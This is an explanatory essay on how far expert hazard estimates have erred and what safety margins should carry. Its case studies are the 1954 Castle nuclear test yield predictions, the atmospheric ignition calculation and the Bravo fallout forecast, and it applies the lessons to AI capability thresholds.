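# How far off expert estimates of hazards have been, and what margins AI capability thresholds should carry

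## What a hazard estimate claims and how its error is measured

A hazard estimate is a prediction of how far the harm from a dangerous activity or event could reach, how long it could last, how many people it could hurt, or how likely it is to happen at all. Governments ask for such estimates before weapons tests and during epidemics, and engineers make them before they build a sea wall or a high-security laboratory. People use them to decide, for example, which streets to evacuate or whether to let someone out of quarantine on day 21. AI developers now make similar estimates of the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous without stronger safeguards. They have only a short record to check their estimates against, while the older fields have decades of estimates and outcomes.

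Many hazard estimates give a *hazard envelope*, the limits (of distance, size, duration or number affected) within which experts expect the harm to stay. An exclusion zone, for example, is an envelope measured in kilometres. Fire crews in North America who reach a leaking chemical tanker look up a downwind distance in a guidebook, then evacuate or shelter the people within it. The *2016 ERG Technical Document*, from PHMSA, the US agency that regulates pipelines and hazardous cargo, describes how analysts calculate these distances. They simulate up to a million accidents for each chemical, varying the container, the size of the leak, the time of day and the weather. For each accident they compute how far downwind the gas stays above a health limit. The guidebook prints the 90th percentile of the results, so the distance is too short in one simulated accident in ten. This is deliberate, because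 evacuations have their own risks and costs.

US flood maps show the level that water has a 1% chance of reaching in any year. Morris County's *Benefits of Freeboard* advises builders to put the lowest floor at least a foot above that level. *Freeboard*, a glossary entry from the US emergency agency FEMA, explains that the extra height compensates for things the calculated level may leave out, such as waves, bridge openings and new building upstream. This extra height, called freeboard, is an example of a *margin*, the distance that people deliberately leave between the best estimate of where danger begins and the point at which they act.

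Health authorities have long quarantined people who may have caught Ebola for 21 days, a period meant to cover the disease's incubation time. *On the Quarantine Period for Ebola Virus* (Haas, 2014) reexamined data on incubation times and estimated that the chance of releasing someone too early was between 0.2% and 12%.

### Extent, duration and probability

A single event is enough to check an estimate of extent, such as whether a gas reached 25 km. Estimates of duration take longer to check, because some events will still be under way when the estimates are scored. If the scorer drops these unfinished cases, the record loses the longest durations and the forecasters' estimates look too long.

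Probabilities are much harder to check. Suppose experts put the chance of an accident at a laboratory at 1 in 1,000 per year, and ten such laboratories run for ten years without an accident. If the true chance were 1 in 100, ten times higher, there would still be about a 37% chance of no accidents in those 100 laboratory-years. One accident would not be conclusive either, since the original estimate implies a 10% chance of at least one.

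### The error factor

The *error factor* is the ratio between outcome and estimate, written as a number above 1, with the direction stated beside it. If planners clear a 10 km radius around a plant and the harm reaches 25 km, their estimate was too low by a factor of 2.5. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the same mistake is a factor of 6.25 when measured by area (about 1,960 square kilometres against 310). Measured by the number of people affected, it is also 6.25 if the population is evenly spread, and far more if there is a city 15 km away. People can make the same mistake look larger or smaller by choosing which quantity to quote, so an error factor means little unless the quantity is stated.

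The same thing happens with durations and probabilities. *Demand for longer quarantine period among common and uncommon COVID-19 infections* estimated that 7–9% of patients would still be infectious after 14 days of isolation, and 1–2% after 21. Isolating patients 50% longer therefore cuts the share of missed cases roughly fivefold. Or suppose engineers call a dam 99.9% safe for the coming year when the true figure is 99%. Their estimate of the chance that the dam holds is off by a factor of only 1.01, but the chance that it fails, which is what people downstream care about, is 10 times what they estimated.

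Percentage errors distort in a different way, by rewarding hazard forecasters for leaning low. *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (Morley, Brito and Welling, 2018) compares two forecasts that are both off by a factor of two. A forecast of 1,000 when the outcome is 500 has an error of 100%, but a forecast of 500 when the outcome is 1,000 has an error of only 50%. The error of a forecast that is too low can never exceed 100%, while there is no limit for one that is too high.

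Ratios avoid this, but they need care when one averages them. Take two forecasts, one too low by a factor of 4 and one too high by a factor of 4. The ratios of outcome to estimate are 4 and 0.25, their ordinary average is 2.125, and it looks as if the forecasters ran low. Turn both ratios upside down and the average is 2.125 again, only now the forecasters seem to have run high. The fix is to average the logarithms and convert back, which gives the geometric mean, the quantity at the centre of the test in *Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015):

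$$\tilde{x} = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln x_i\right)$$

Here it is 1, so the forecasts did not lean in either direction, even though each was off by a factor of 4. To measure the typical size of the error, Morley and colleagues ignore the sign of each logarithm and take the median, which here converts back to a factor of 4. A fair account of a set of forecasts needs both the lean and the typical size of the error.

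The logarithm of zero is undefined, so cases in which experts predicted harm and none occurred must either be dropped or be given an arbitrary floor. The log error is also the same size for a sea wall half the necessary height as for one twice the necessary height. That is fine for measuring error but a bad guide to how high to build the wall, so the margin should account for the difference in consequences between building too low and building too high.

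Chang and Hanna (2004) suggest in *Air quality model performance evaluation* that a good air-pollution model should scatter within about a factor of two. So errors of that size are normal even in a field where people can test their predictions against measured concentrations.

### Best estimates, ranges and worst cases

Suppose the planners at the plant had given a best estimate of 10 km, a 90% range of 5 to 20 km, and a worst case of 30 km, and the harm then reached 25 km. The best estimate was too low by a factor of 2.5. The outcome also fell outside the range, but honest 90% ranges should miss one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence that the planners' ranges are too narrow. The harm did stay within the worst case. Critics could accurately cite the best estimate and defenders the worst case, so each number needs its own score.

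A single-number estimate could be, for example, a mean or a particular percentile. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that nobody can score it fairly without first specifying which one the forecaster was supposed to report. Squared error suits means and absolute error suits medians. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) found that absolute error ranked invented forecasters of differing skill correctly when they reported medians, but wrongly when they reported means.

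Estimates given as ranges are judged by their *calibration*, which compares how often outcomes fall inside the ranges with how often the experts said they would. The simplest measure is coverage, which *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) defines as the fraction of stated ranges that contain the true value. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) measured coverage for a project that pooled projections from several modelling teams. Ranges meant to contain weekly case counts 95% of the time contained them 79% of the time for the pooled projection and about 40% of the time for a typical single model.

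Forecasters can improve their coverage by widening their ranges, since a range of 0 to 1,000 km will nearly always contain the answer. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains a score that adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. The planners' range of 5 to 20 km missed by 5 km, so it scores 15 for width plus 20 × 5 for the miss, or 115. A range of 2 to 40 km would have contained the outcome and scored 38. The score has separate penalties for outcomes above and below the range, which show whether a forecaster tends to estimate too low or too high.

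A worst-case estimate is hard to score unless its author attached a probability to it. If the estimate was a 90th percentile, the harm should exceed it one time in ten, and the score for that percentile penalizes each kilometre by which the harm exceeds the estimate nine times as heavily as each kilometre by which it falls short. Without a probability, we can only check whether the harm exceeded the estimate, and one such failure doesn't show how cautious the author meant to be.

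### Parameter error and model error

Suppose an engineer estimates how far water would run if a tank on a hill above a village burst. The engineer takes the tank's volume from the records as 400 cubic metres and assumes that the water would spread across the open field below. If the tank really holds 1,000 cubic metres, the engineer has made a *parameter error*, a wrong value for a quantity in the calculation, and using the right volume corrects the estimate. If the volume is right but a sunken lane across the field would carry the water straight to the village, the engineer has made a *model error*, a wrong or missing mechanism in the calculation. Changing the volume can't fix this. The engineer might repeat the calculation for every volume from 300 to 1,200 cubic metres and publish the results as a range. That range would seem to account for the uncertainty, but it would still leave out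 the village because every calculation omits the lane.

Stated ranges can be too narrow, in large part because they may leave out the possibility that the model is wrong. Variance and similar statistics describe only random variation within a model, as a National Academies text on ecological risk points out. The error from using a wrong model can be much larger than that variation. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 1994) notes that two models of how a chemical causes cancer, fitted to the same data, can give risks that differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

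The chemical-spill distances have the same weakness. A 90th percentile over a million simulated accidents allows for bad weather and large leaks, but not for anything that every simulation leaves out. Until the 2016 edition, the simulations left out how chlorine and some other gases react with plants and soil, which removes gas from the air and shortens the dangerous distance. Model error can therefore also make an estimate too cautious. Freeboard is cruder than a percentile, but it covers some of what the calculation leaves out.

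A very small probability is especially exposed to this problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, whose example of model failure is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, point out that a reported probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $p$ be the reported chance of catastrophe, $f$ the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and $q$ the chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then

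$$(1 - f)\,p + f\,q$$

When experts report a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, that figure applies only if their argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, then the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the reported figure.

If a hazard is estimated at one in a billion, an unknown flaw in the estimate matters mainly because the true probability could be higher, since there is hardly any room for it to be lower. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that it could just as well be lower. The argument's inputs are weaker, so the formula is a good reason to distrust a tiny estimate but a poor way to calculate a better one. For the chance of a flaw, they use retractions, and one analysis estimated that between 0.1% and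 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also borrows error rates from other scientific work, and arrives at a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is in error. There is usually no data on the chance of catastrophe given a flaw.

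### Why famous failures cannot give a failure rate

Suppose experts make 1,000 hazard estimates and ten of them fail badly. People hold inquiries and write books about those ten, and forget the other 990. Any overestimates among the 990 are forgotten too, because usually nothing happens when an exclusion zone is three times too large. Because of this selection problem, someone who learns about hazard estimates from the books will find ten failures in ten cases.

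How wrong an earthquake map appears can depend on which places are checked. *NDSHA* (2017), which promotes a rival method, criticises the standard probabilistic maps by listing deadly earthquakes in areas they rated low-risk, including Spitak in Armenia in 1988 and Tohoku in Japan in 2011. That list suggests the maps are too low. *A new probabilistic shift away from seismic hazard reality in Italy?* (2014), also favourable to the rival method, compared maps of Italy with 1,341 observations of past shaking and found that two probabilistic maps dramatically overestimate the hazard there. Both could be right, since a map can be far too low in a few places and too high in most. Some of these maps also show the level of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding within 50 years. Even if such a map were perfect, about one place in ten would exceed its level in that time, so a long list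 of those places would not by itself show that the map was too low.

Famous failures are still good evidence of how large an error can get and how it came about. To learn how often experts err, researchers have to collect estimates before anyone knows the outcomes, or else collect all the estimates, including the accurate ones.

### Projections of what happens if nobody acts

Some estimates depend on stated assumptions. Howerton and colleagues call these projections and distinguish them from forecasts of what will happen. Suppose a health ministry projects 100,000 deaths if nobody changes their behaviour. The government then closes schools, people stay at home, and 10,000 die. The situation the ministry described never came about, so the tenfold difference does not measure the projection's error. The projection may have helped prevent that situation, if it alarmed people into acting.

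Someone whose projection was bad can use the same defence. If doing nothing would in fact have led to 20,000 deaths, the ministry could still point to the 10,000 deaths and say that the measures worked. So the outcome neither confirms nor refutes the projection. One can partly check it by looking at the weeks before anyone reacted, at places that did little, or at how well a companion projection for the policy the government actually adopted matched the outcome.

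For the COVID-19 project, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after an unforeseen variant had taken over, which happened on average 22 weeks into a projection, and kept the scenarios closest to the real vaccination and variant data. They measured calibration on the remaining 31% of the material, so the poor coverage of the single models is mostly not due to failed assumptions. This method cannot always be used. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* warns that some assumptions, such as the effect of a public-health measure, may be impossible to measure even afterwards, and that counterfactual scenarios are particularly hard to evaluate.

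### AI thresholds as hazard estimates

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a rule calls for stronger safeguards. Like a hazard envelope, it marks a limit below which developers expect their existing safeguards to contain the harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common type of threshold in developers' safety frameworks and as an indirect proxy for risk. Developers can't measure a model's ability directly, so they also choose an *evaluation cutoff*, the test score they take as a sign that a model has reached, or is near, the threshold. They must therefore estimate both where danger begins and which score corresponds to it, and an error in either estimate can let a dangerous model through. Neither estimate is easy to make. The Future of Life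 Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the developer Anthropic's policy, in which the company said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". A margin here would mean acting at a lower score than the one at which developers think the danger starts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a margin.

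## Predicted and actual yields in the 1954 Castle nuclear tests

Castle was a series of six nuclear tests that the United States conducted in the Marshall Islands between 1 March and 14 May 1954. Before each test, weapon designers predicted its *yield*, the energy the explosion would release, expressed as the equivalent weight of TNT (a megaton is a million tons). Scientists then measured the actual yield, so each prediction can be compared with an outcome. The first test, Bravo, is a famous failure of prediction. Including all six tests, even those predicted accurately, reduces the selection bias of studying Bravo alone.

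The designers had little experience to draw on. Castle tested large thermonuclear devices, which get energy from the fusion of hydrogen nuclei. *Castle Series, 1954*, an official history (Martin and Rowland, 1982), identifies a 1952 test called Mike as the first explosion to get a substantial share of its energy from fusion.

Joint Task Force 7, the military and civilian organisation that ran the series, originally scheduled a test called Koon last because it would probably wreck a nearby airstrip. After Bravo's blast reached further than expected, planners worried that the other explosions would damage Koon's device, which was nearly complete on its island, and moved the test up to third.

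The table shows, in megatons, the yields that designers predicted in February 1954, their revised predictions after Bravo, and the measured yields that Martin and Rowland report. Where a prediction is a range, the error factor uses the midpoint.

| Test | Predicted in February | Revised after Bravo | Measured | Error factor, February | Error factor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo (1 March) | 6 | – | 15 | 2.5 too low | – |
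| Romeo (27 March) | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.75 too low | 1.4 too low |
| Koon (7 April) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 9.1 too high | 13.6 too high |
| Union (26 April) | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 | 2.0 too low | 1.1 too high |
| Nectar (14 May) | 1.8 | 1–3 | 1.69 | 1.1 too high | 1.2 too high |

The predictions are less well documented than the results. Censors deleted the yields from the public version of the commander's report, Clarkson's *Final Report, Operation Castle* (1954). A task force schedule has the same February figures for Romeo and Koon, but the other predictions come from later histories.

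The February predictions were off by a median factor of 2.5. Bravo's prediction, the famous failure, was off by the same factor, so its error was typical of the series. Romeo's prediction was slightly worse, and Koon's was much worse, though it was too high rather than too low.

Koon strongly affects whether the designers' predictions look too low on average. The geometric mean of the five ratios of actual to predicted yield is 1.07, which suggests almost no bias. Without Koon, it rises to 1.9, meaning that the other four tests gave nearly twice the predicted yield on average. The median of the five ratios, which is less sensitive to one extreme case, is 2.0. The designers probably tended to predict too low, but they could also be badly wrong in the other direction.

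Here too, the size of an error depends on the quantity used to measure it. Bravo exceeded its predicted yield by 9 megatons, about ten times Koon's shortfall of 0.89 megatons, although Koon's error factor is much larger. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so Bravo's error factor of 2.5 in energy is only about 1.4 in distance.

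The task force schedule also gave a yield range for each test. Nectar's yield fell inside its range, but Romeo's was well above its range of 1.5 to 7 megatons, and Koon's was below its range of 0.3 to 2.5 megatons. Three ranges are too few to measure calibration, but two misses in opposite directions suggest that the designers underestimated their uncertainty.

### What the designers learned from Bravo

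Bravo exceeded its predicted yield because of a model error. The designers had assumed that part of its fuel would add nothing to the explosion, but it added a great deal.

Romeo's prediction very likely suffered from the same omission, so the two misses are not independent, and the five tests provide less evidence of how often designers err than five unrelated tests would.

After Bravo, the designers doubled their prediction for Romeo, roughly doubled the one for Union, and raised the one for Koon by half. For the four remaining tests, the median error factor fell from 2.4 to 1.3. The yields of Union and Nectar were both within their new ranges, which were also wider than the earlier predictions. The prediction for Union changed from 3–4 megatons to 5–10 megatons.

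The task force issued the revised schedule on 14 April, after it had fired Romeo and Koon. The designers presumably made the revised predictions for those two tests before firing them, since the figures are far from the results. But by 14 April they could also use Romeo's result to predict Union and Nectar, so the improvement may not be due to Bravo alone.

The revised prediction for Koon was 13.6 times too high, worse than the original, which was 9.1 times too high. The device came from a different laboratory, at Livermore in California, and its design failed for reasons unrelated to Bravo's higher-than-predicted yield. Nobody could have learned from Bravo whether Koon would work properly. The designers had discovered one mechanism missing from their predictions and corrected for it, but this did not help predict Koon's yield.

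The task force learned from Koon's failure that a similar device in the series would not work as intended, according to *Castle Bravo*, a history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The task force cancelled that test although the device was ready.

Raising Koon's predicted yield was a mistake, but it was harmless for safety because a smaller explosion than planned doesn't endanger people who have prepared for a larger one. However, one project at Koon failed because its instrumented concrete cubicle received only about a tenth of the predicted blast.

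Yankee, the fifth explosion, does not belong in the table because Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed most of the devices, replaced the original device. The original had a predicted yield of 8 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that Bravo's success made it obsolete, and that the task force's scientific leaders, Alvin Graves and William Ogle, cancelled it even though it was already assembled on site. Graves argued that it might have been the highest-yield American device ever tested and that there was too little reason to explode it.

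Designers predicted that the replacement device would yield 9.5 megatons, with a range of 7.5 to 11.5. It yielded 13.5, which was above the range and 1.4 times the estimate, even though they made this prediction after Bravo. Adding it to the four revised predictions raises their median error factor from 1.3 to 1.4. Comparing 13.5 with the original prediction of 8 would give a factor of 1.7, but that prediction was for a different device.

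### The maximum possible yield

The task force had an upper limit for Bravo's yield as well as a best estimate. Los Alamos sent the limit by radiotelegram on 18 February 1954, at the request of the task force's scientific staff. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the designers thought the maximum possible yield could be as large as the 15 megatons that Bravo eventually produced. The message described this limit as "not expected" but as something to be "allowed for in safety considerations".

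The task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield, and equipment and buildings against the most probable one. In December 1953, while still pressing Los Alamos for an official figure, Ogle told planners to set aircraft distances and other safety measures for Bravo by his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

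According to Clarkson, the nearest people when Bravo exploded were a small firing party in a bunker about twenty miles away, and the task force's ships near Bikini were at least thirty miles away. Blast damage and contamination forced the task force to close its camps on Bikini Atoll and run later tests there mainly from ships. The hazard envelope for immediate harm to people was therefore large enough, but the one for property, which planners had drawn around the best estimate of the yield, was too small. Neither protected the inhabited atolls that Bravo's fallout reached, and Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached them even at the predicted yield.

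Bravo's yield was at or just below the estimated maximum, which was about 2.5 times the best estimate. The designers had not foreseen the extra contribution from the fuel, so it seems that their allowance for other uncertainties happened to be large enough to cover it. The same allowance would not have been enough for every test in the series. Applied to the February predictions, it would have set Romeo's limit at 10 megatons, and Romeo yielded 11. Koon, Union and Nectar would have stayed within their limits, as would Yankee's replacement device measured against its own prediction.

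The "maximum possible" yield also had no stated probability. Reaching it should have worried the designers if they meant a physical limit, but one such result in six tests would be unremarkable if they meant a yield with roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being reached.

### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

Some of the questions before a test were about different kinds of harm. Clarkson reports that scientists asked shortly before two large explosions, one during Castle and the other Mike in 1952, whether the explosion might cause a tsunami. The commander found this "disconcerting". Both times the scientific director studied the question and assured him that there would be no tsunami under the conditions of that test. Clarkson expected the question to keep coming up until someone settled it with suitable experiments.

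During the Second World War, physicists had faced a more extreme version of this problem. They worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused with one another, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists had ruled out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, according to a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites the interview and adds that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth. The best-known written version of the calculation is a later Los Alamos report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin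 and Edward Teller. An online archive of nuclear history, *Document list*, dates the report to 16 August 1946.

LA-602 compares how fast burning air gains energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it loses energy through radiation from hot electrons. Most of this radiation escapes because the surrounding air is transparent to it. A reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the losses were larger at every temperature they considered.

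They knew little about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they came into contact. They also assumed that each reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one they thought relevant, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. They cited measurements of neutrons striking nitrogen, in which the likelihood of a reaction peaked at about a sixteenth of the value they assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. They also considered hydrogen, since an explosion over the sea could fill the air with steam, and concluded it would not change the result.

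The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of only about 1.6. Heating a large enough volume of air to that temperature would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration. Even then, they argued, radiation escaping from a large volume of hot air would collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy, which would quench the reaction.

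The safety factor of 1.6 is smaller than the typical error in the Castle predictions, which was a factor of 2.5, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. The Castle figure is the ratio between a best estimate and the outcome, whereas the physicists calculated the 1.6 after making several assumptions that favoured ignition. The margin between their best estimate and ignition was therefore larger than 1.6, though they did not know by how much.

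They also mentioned a remote possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. They warned that even a fire that went out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect ignition, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable.

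### Ord's comparison with Bravo

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, compares the ignition calculation with the one for Bravo. He observes that physicists made two major thermonuclear calculations and got one right and one wrong. He argues that this record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he does not conclude that the chance of destroying the world was 50%.

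This argument has some merit. Highly capable physicists worked on both problems, some of them at the same laboratory, and the Bravo designers had almost another decade of research to draw on. They still left out a reaction that more than doubled the yield. That omission makes it hard to be certain that the earlier calculation, where a mistake could have killed everyone, left nothing out.

But the comparison is a weak measure of reliability. It has only two cases, and one was chosen because it went wrong. It also compares different kinds of estimate. The figure of 6 megatons was the designers' best guess, while LA-602 was an attempt to show that even the worst case was safe. The closest equivalent for Bravo is the estimate of its maximum possible yield, which the test did not exceed. On this more even comparison, physicists were right both times, but two cases are still too few to give a reliable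 failure rate.

The two calculations also differed in how much a forgotten reaction could affect them. To predict a yield, the designers had to add up what each reaction would contribute, so any reaction they left out made the answer too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted at every contact and released a very large amount of energy each time. Another reaction between the same nuclei could have changed their conclusion only if it released much more energy than that. This assumption protected them against the kind of mistake the Bravo designers made, but not against every model error. If they had overestimated how fast hot air loses energy, overestimating the energy released might not have been enough to compensate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed arguments still applies to that part of the calculation.

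The fact that the atmosphere has never caught fire supports the calculation less than it seems to, because if the calculation had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the failure. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked for better measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei react, which can test the calculation without that bias.

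## Fallout forecasts: Castle Bravo in 1954 and British sheep farms after Chernobyl

Before Bravo, the task force also had to forecast where fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion lifts into the air, would land. Forecasters expected dangerous fallout around Bikini but not on any inhabited atoll. Within five hours of the explosion, potentially lethal amounts were landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away.

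Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 island residents received excessive doses. This total seems to be the sum of 264 people the task force evacuated from four atolls, including 28 American servicemen, and the 401 people listed as living on Ailuk, whom it did not evacuate. The 64 people on Rongelap Island received an estimated 130 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure), while the task force's limit for its own personnel was 3.9. Over the next few weeks, people from Rongelap developed skin burns, hair loss and low blood counts. Utirik, 315 miles from the explosion, received about 17 roentgens.

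The forecasters had expected none of these people to be harmed, so an error factor for the number affected would not be meaningful. They misjudged the size of the cloud, and that error can be meaningfully expressed as a factor.

### How the forecasters calculated where fallout would land

The forecasters assumed that radioactive particles would fall at about 5,000 feet an hour, drifting with the wind at each height. A particle starting at 35,000 feet would take seven hours to land, and they added up its drift in each layer of air to find where. Repeating this for every starting height gave a line of landing points, which passed 45 miles from Rongelap at its closest. They also drew an exclusion area that allowed for the width of the cloud and the spread of debris as it travels.

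The Castle Bravo forecasters treated the source of the debris as a column 15 miles wide, reaching to the stratosphere, the stable layer of air that begins roughly ten miles up in the tropics. They knew the cloud would rise well into the stratosphere but expected any debris there to stay up until it was no longer dangerous.

This belief came largely from the Mike test of 1952. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, yet monitors found only traces of fallout outside the closed area around the test site. They could account for only about 5% of the debris, according to Joint Task Force Seven's *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954), a memorandum that Clarkson and Graves signed six weeks after Bravo. One explanation was that the stratosphere had trapped the rest. But much of it may have fallen into the sea unmeasured, because scientists did not survey fallout across the open ocean until the Yankee test in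 May 1954.

Before the Mike test, the task force moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship because nobody knew how fallout from such a large explosion would behave. Monitors found no contamination on Ujelang afterwards. The task force evacuated nobody before Bravo because it expected no significant fallout on inhabited islands.

Elbert Pate, the staff weather officer, argued in 1953 that the trapping theory made wind direction less important, so the task force could relax its rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands. The task force kept the rule because it had no proof that debris would stay up. But the forecasters left the stratosphere out of their calculation because they reasoned that debris falling from there at 5,000 feet an hour would take more than 12 hours to land and would by then be too weak and scattered to matter. They had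 at least one warning, in July 1953, when Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from the top of it.

### Why three margins were not enough

The forecasters knew they had little data on large explosions at ground level, so they added three margins they had not used for smaller tests.

| Quantity | Usual value | Value for Bravo | What happened |
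|---|---|---|---|
| Time in which significant fallout could land | 6 hours | 12 hours | Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll within 5 hours and continued for about 12 more |
| Smallest particles considered | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres | Particles on Rongelap measured up to 500 micrometres |
| Sideways spread, on each side | 10 degrees | 15 degrees | The cloud itself was 66 to 100 miles wide |

Smaller particles fall more slowly and drift further, so including them enlarged the exclusion area. Kunkle and Ristvet write that this doubled the area, but Joint Task Force Seven wrote in its memorandum that it doubled the distances. The memorandum fits the physics better, because a small particle's falling speed is roughly proportional to the square of its diameter. A 70-micrometre particle therefore takes about twice as long to land as a 100-micrometre one and drifts about twice as far. The margin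 was generous but in the wrong direction, because the fallout from the stratosphere consisted of particles larger than 100 micrometres, which fell faster than the forecasters had assumed.

Bravo's fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral and rose into the stratosphere, where the top of the cloud spread to 75 miles across within ten minutes. Coarse grains soon began to fall. To land within five hours, they must have fallen at more than twice the assumed speed.

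In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet consider best, about 90% of the fallout came from the top of the cloud, which was 66 miles wide, and the rest came from a stem 4 miles wide. Joint Task Force Seven estimated that the source was about 100 miles wide. The assumed width of 15 miles was therefore too small by a factor of 4.4 to 6.7, or 19 to 44 by area. However, the memorandum gives 15 miles as the radius, which would reduce the error in width to a factor of 2.2 to 3.3.

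Rongelap Island was about 40 miles outside the exclusion area even with all three margins. At that distance, raising the spread from 10 to 15 degrees had moved the border by only about 11 miles. Doubling the assumed width of the column would have moved it by another 7.5 miles. When Kunkle and Ristvet instead moved the border out by roughly the extra radius of the real cloud, both Rongelap and neighbouring Rongerik Atoll were inside it.

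The forecasters' model left out the main source of the fallout. Their margins allowed for errors in the quantities the model included, so they could not be relied on to cover a missing mechanism.

It is unclear whether a simpler method would have warned them. In *Radioactive Fallout*, a memorandum written after the test, the Air Force officer Lulejian claimed that nobody would have fired Bravo if forecasters had scaled up the fallout from Jangle, a 1.1-kiloton test in Nevada in 1951. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that Navy scientists did scale it up, months before Bravo, and that their map showed the inhabited atolls far from any dangerous fallout. Both methods extrapolated from Jangle to an explosion thousands of times larger, so neither deserved much confidence.

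### Higher yield or a change in the wind

The size of the cloud does not depend strongly on yield, so Kunkle and Ristvet disagree with the common view that Bravo's unexpectedly high yield was to blame for the fallout. The Union test's yield of 6.9 megatons was close to what designers had predicted for Bravo, and its cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. That was narrower than Bravo's cloud but still three times as wide as the assumed column.

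All the Castle tests at Bikini left measurable fallout on Rongelap. Koon left about 6 roentgens there, compared with 3.4 from Union and 1.7 from Yankee, although Union was about 60 times as powerful as Koon and Yankee about 120 times. One likely reason is that Koon exploded on land, while the other two exploded on barges in the lagoon. Explosions on land or on a reef, like Bravo's, throw up more of the coarse particles that fall quickly.

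This is good evidence that fallout would have reached the atolls at the predicted yield, but weak evidence of the dose. Union's fallout on Rongelap was below the task force's limit for its own personnel. Joint Task Force Seven treated radioactivity as proportional to yield, and the same assumption gives a rough estimate of the dose. A person who stayed on Rongelap would have accumulated about 180 roentgens from Bravo. Dividing this by 2.5, the error factor for the yield, gives 72 roentgens, about 18 times the limit. The dose might have been lower, because the atolls were at the edge of the fallout and a narrower cloud might have dropped less there. The high yield made the exposure worse, but the test would probably have been dangerous at the predicted yield too.

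At first, the official explanation was that the wind had shifted south of its predicted path, as Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, told the press on 31 March. Weather officers in Joint Task Force Seven objected that this unfairly discredited them. The task force found that the important high-altitude winds differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, well within the normal error.

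The ten-degree error amounts to about 22 miles at Rongelap's distance, and it was in the wrong direction, so it may have raised the dose. But it can't explain the failure by itself, because Kunkle and Ristvet's enlarged exclusion area is based on the forecast winds and already includes both atolls.

### What critics say the task force knew

Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed Bravo, and Ristvet at the defence agency that published their history. They rely mainly on official records and devote a chapter to rebutting testimony from a 1994 congressional hearing. At that hearing, Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini, accused officials of deliberately setting off the bomb even though they "knew exactly which way the winds were headed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Islanders Accuse U.S. in Radiation Case*.

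The task force's own memorandum supports part of this charge. At a briefing about seven hours before the explosion, forecasters predicted that winds at around 20,000 feet would carry debris towards Rongelap and Rongerik, but judged these winds too slow to carry significant fallout that far. Later that night they recommended moving ships southeast of Bikini from at least 30 miles away to at least 50.

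Kunkle and Ristvet call it "insulting nonsense" to suggest that commanders knowingly exposed the islanders. They argue that the ships moved because of danger near Bikini, and that the forecast showed the inhabited atolls would be safe. The documents fit a mistaken forecast better than a deliberate exposure. They also show that the task force relied heavily on that forecast, since nobody had told the islanders what to do if fallout arrived, and the US Pacific command had declined to set aside transport for evacuating them.

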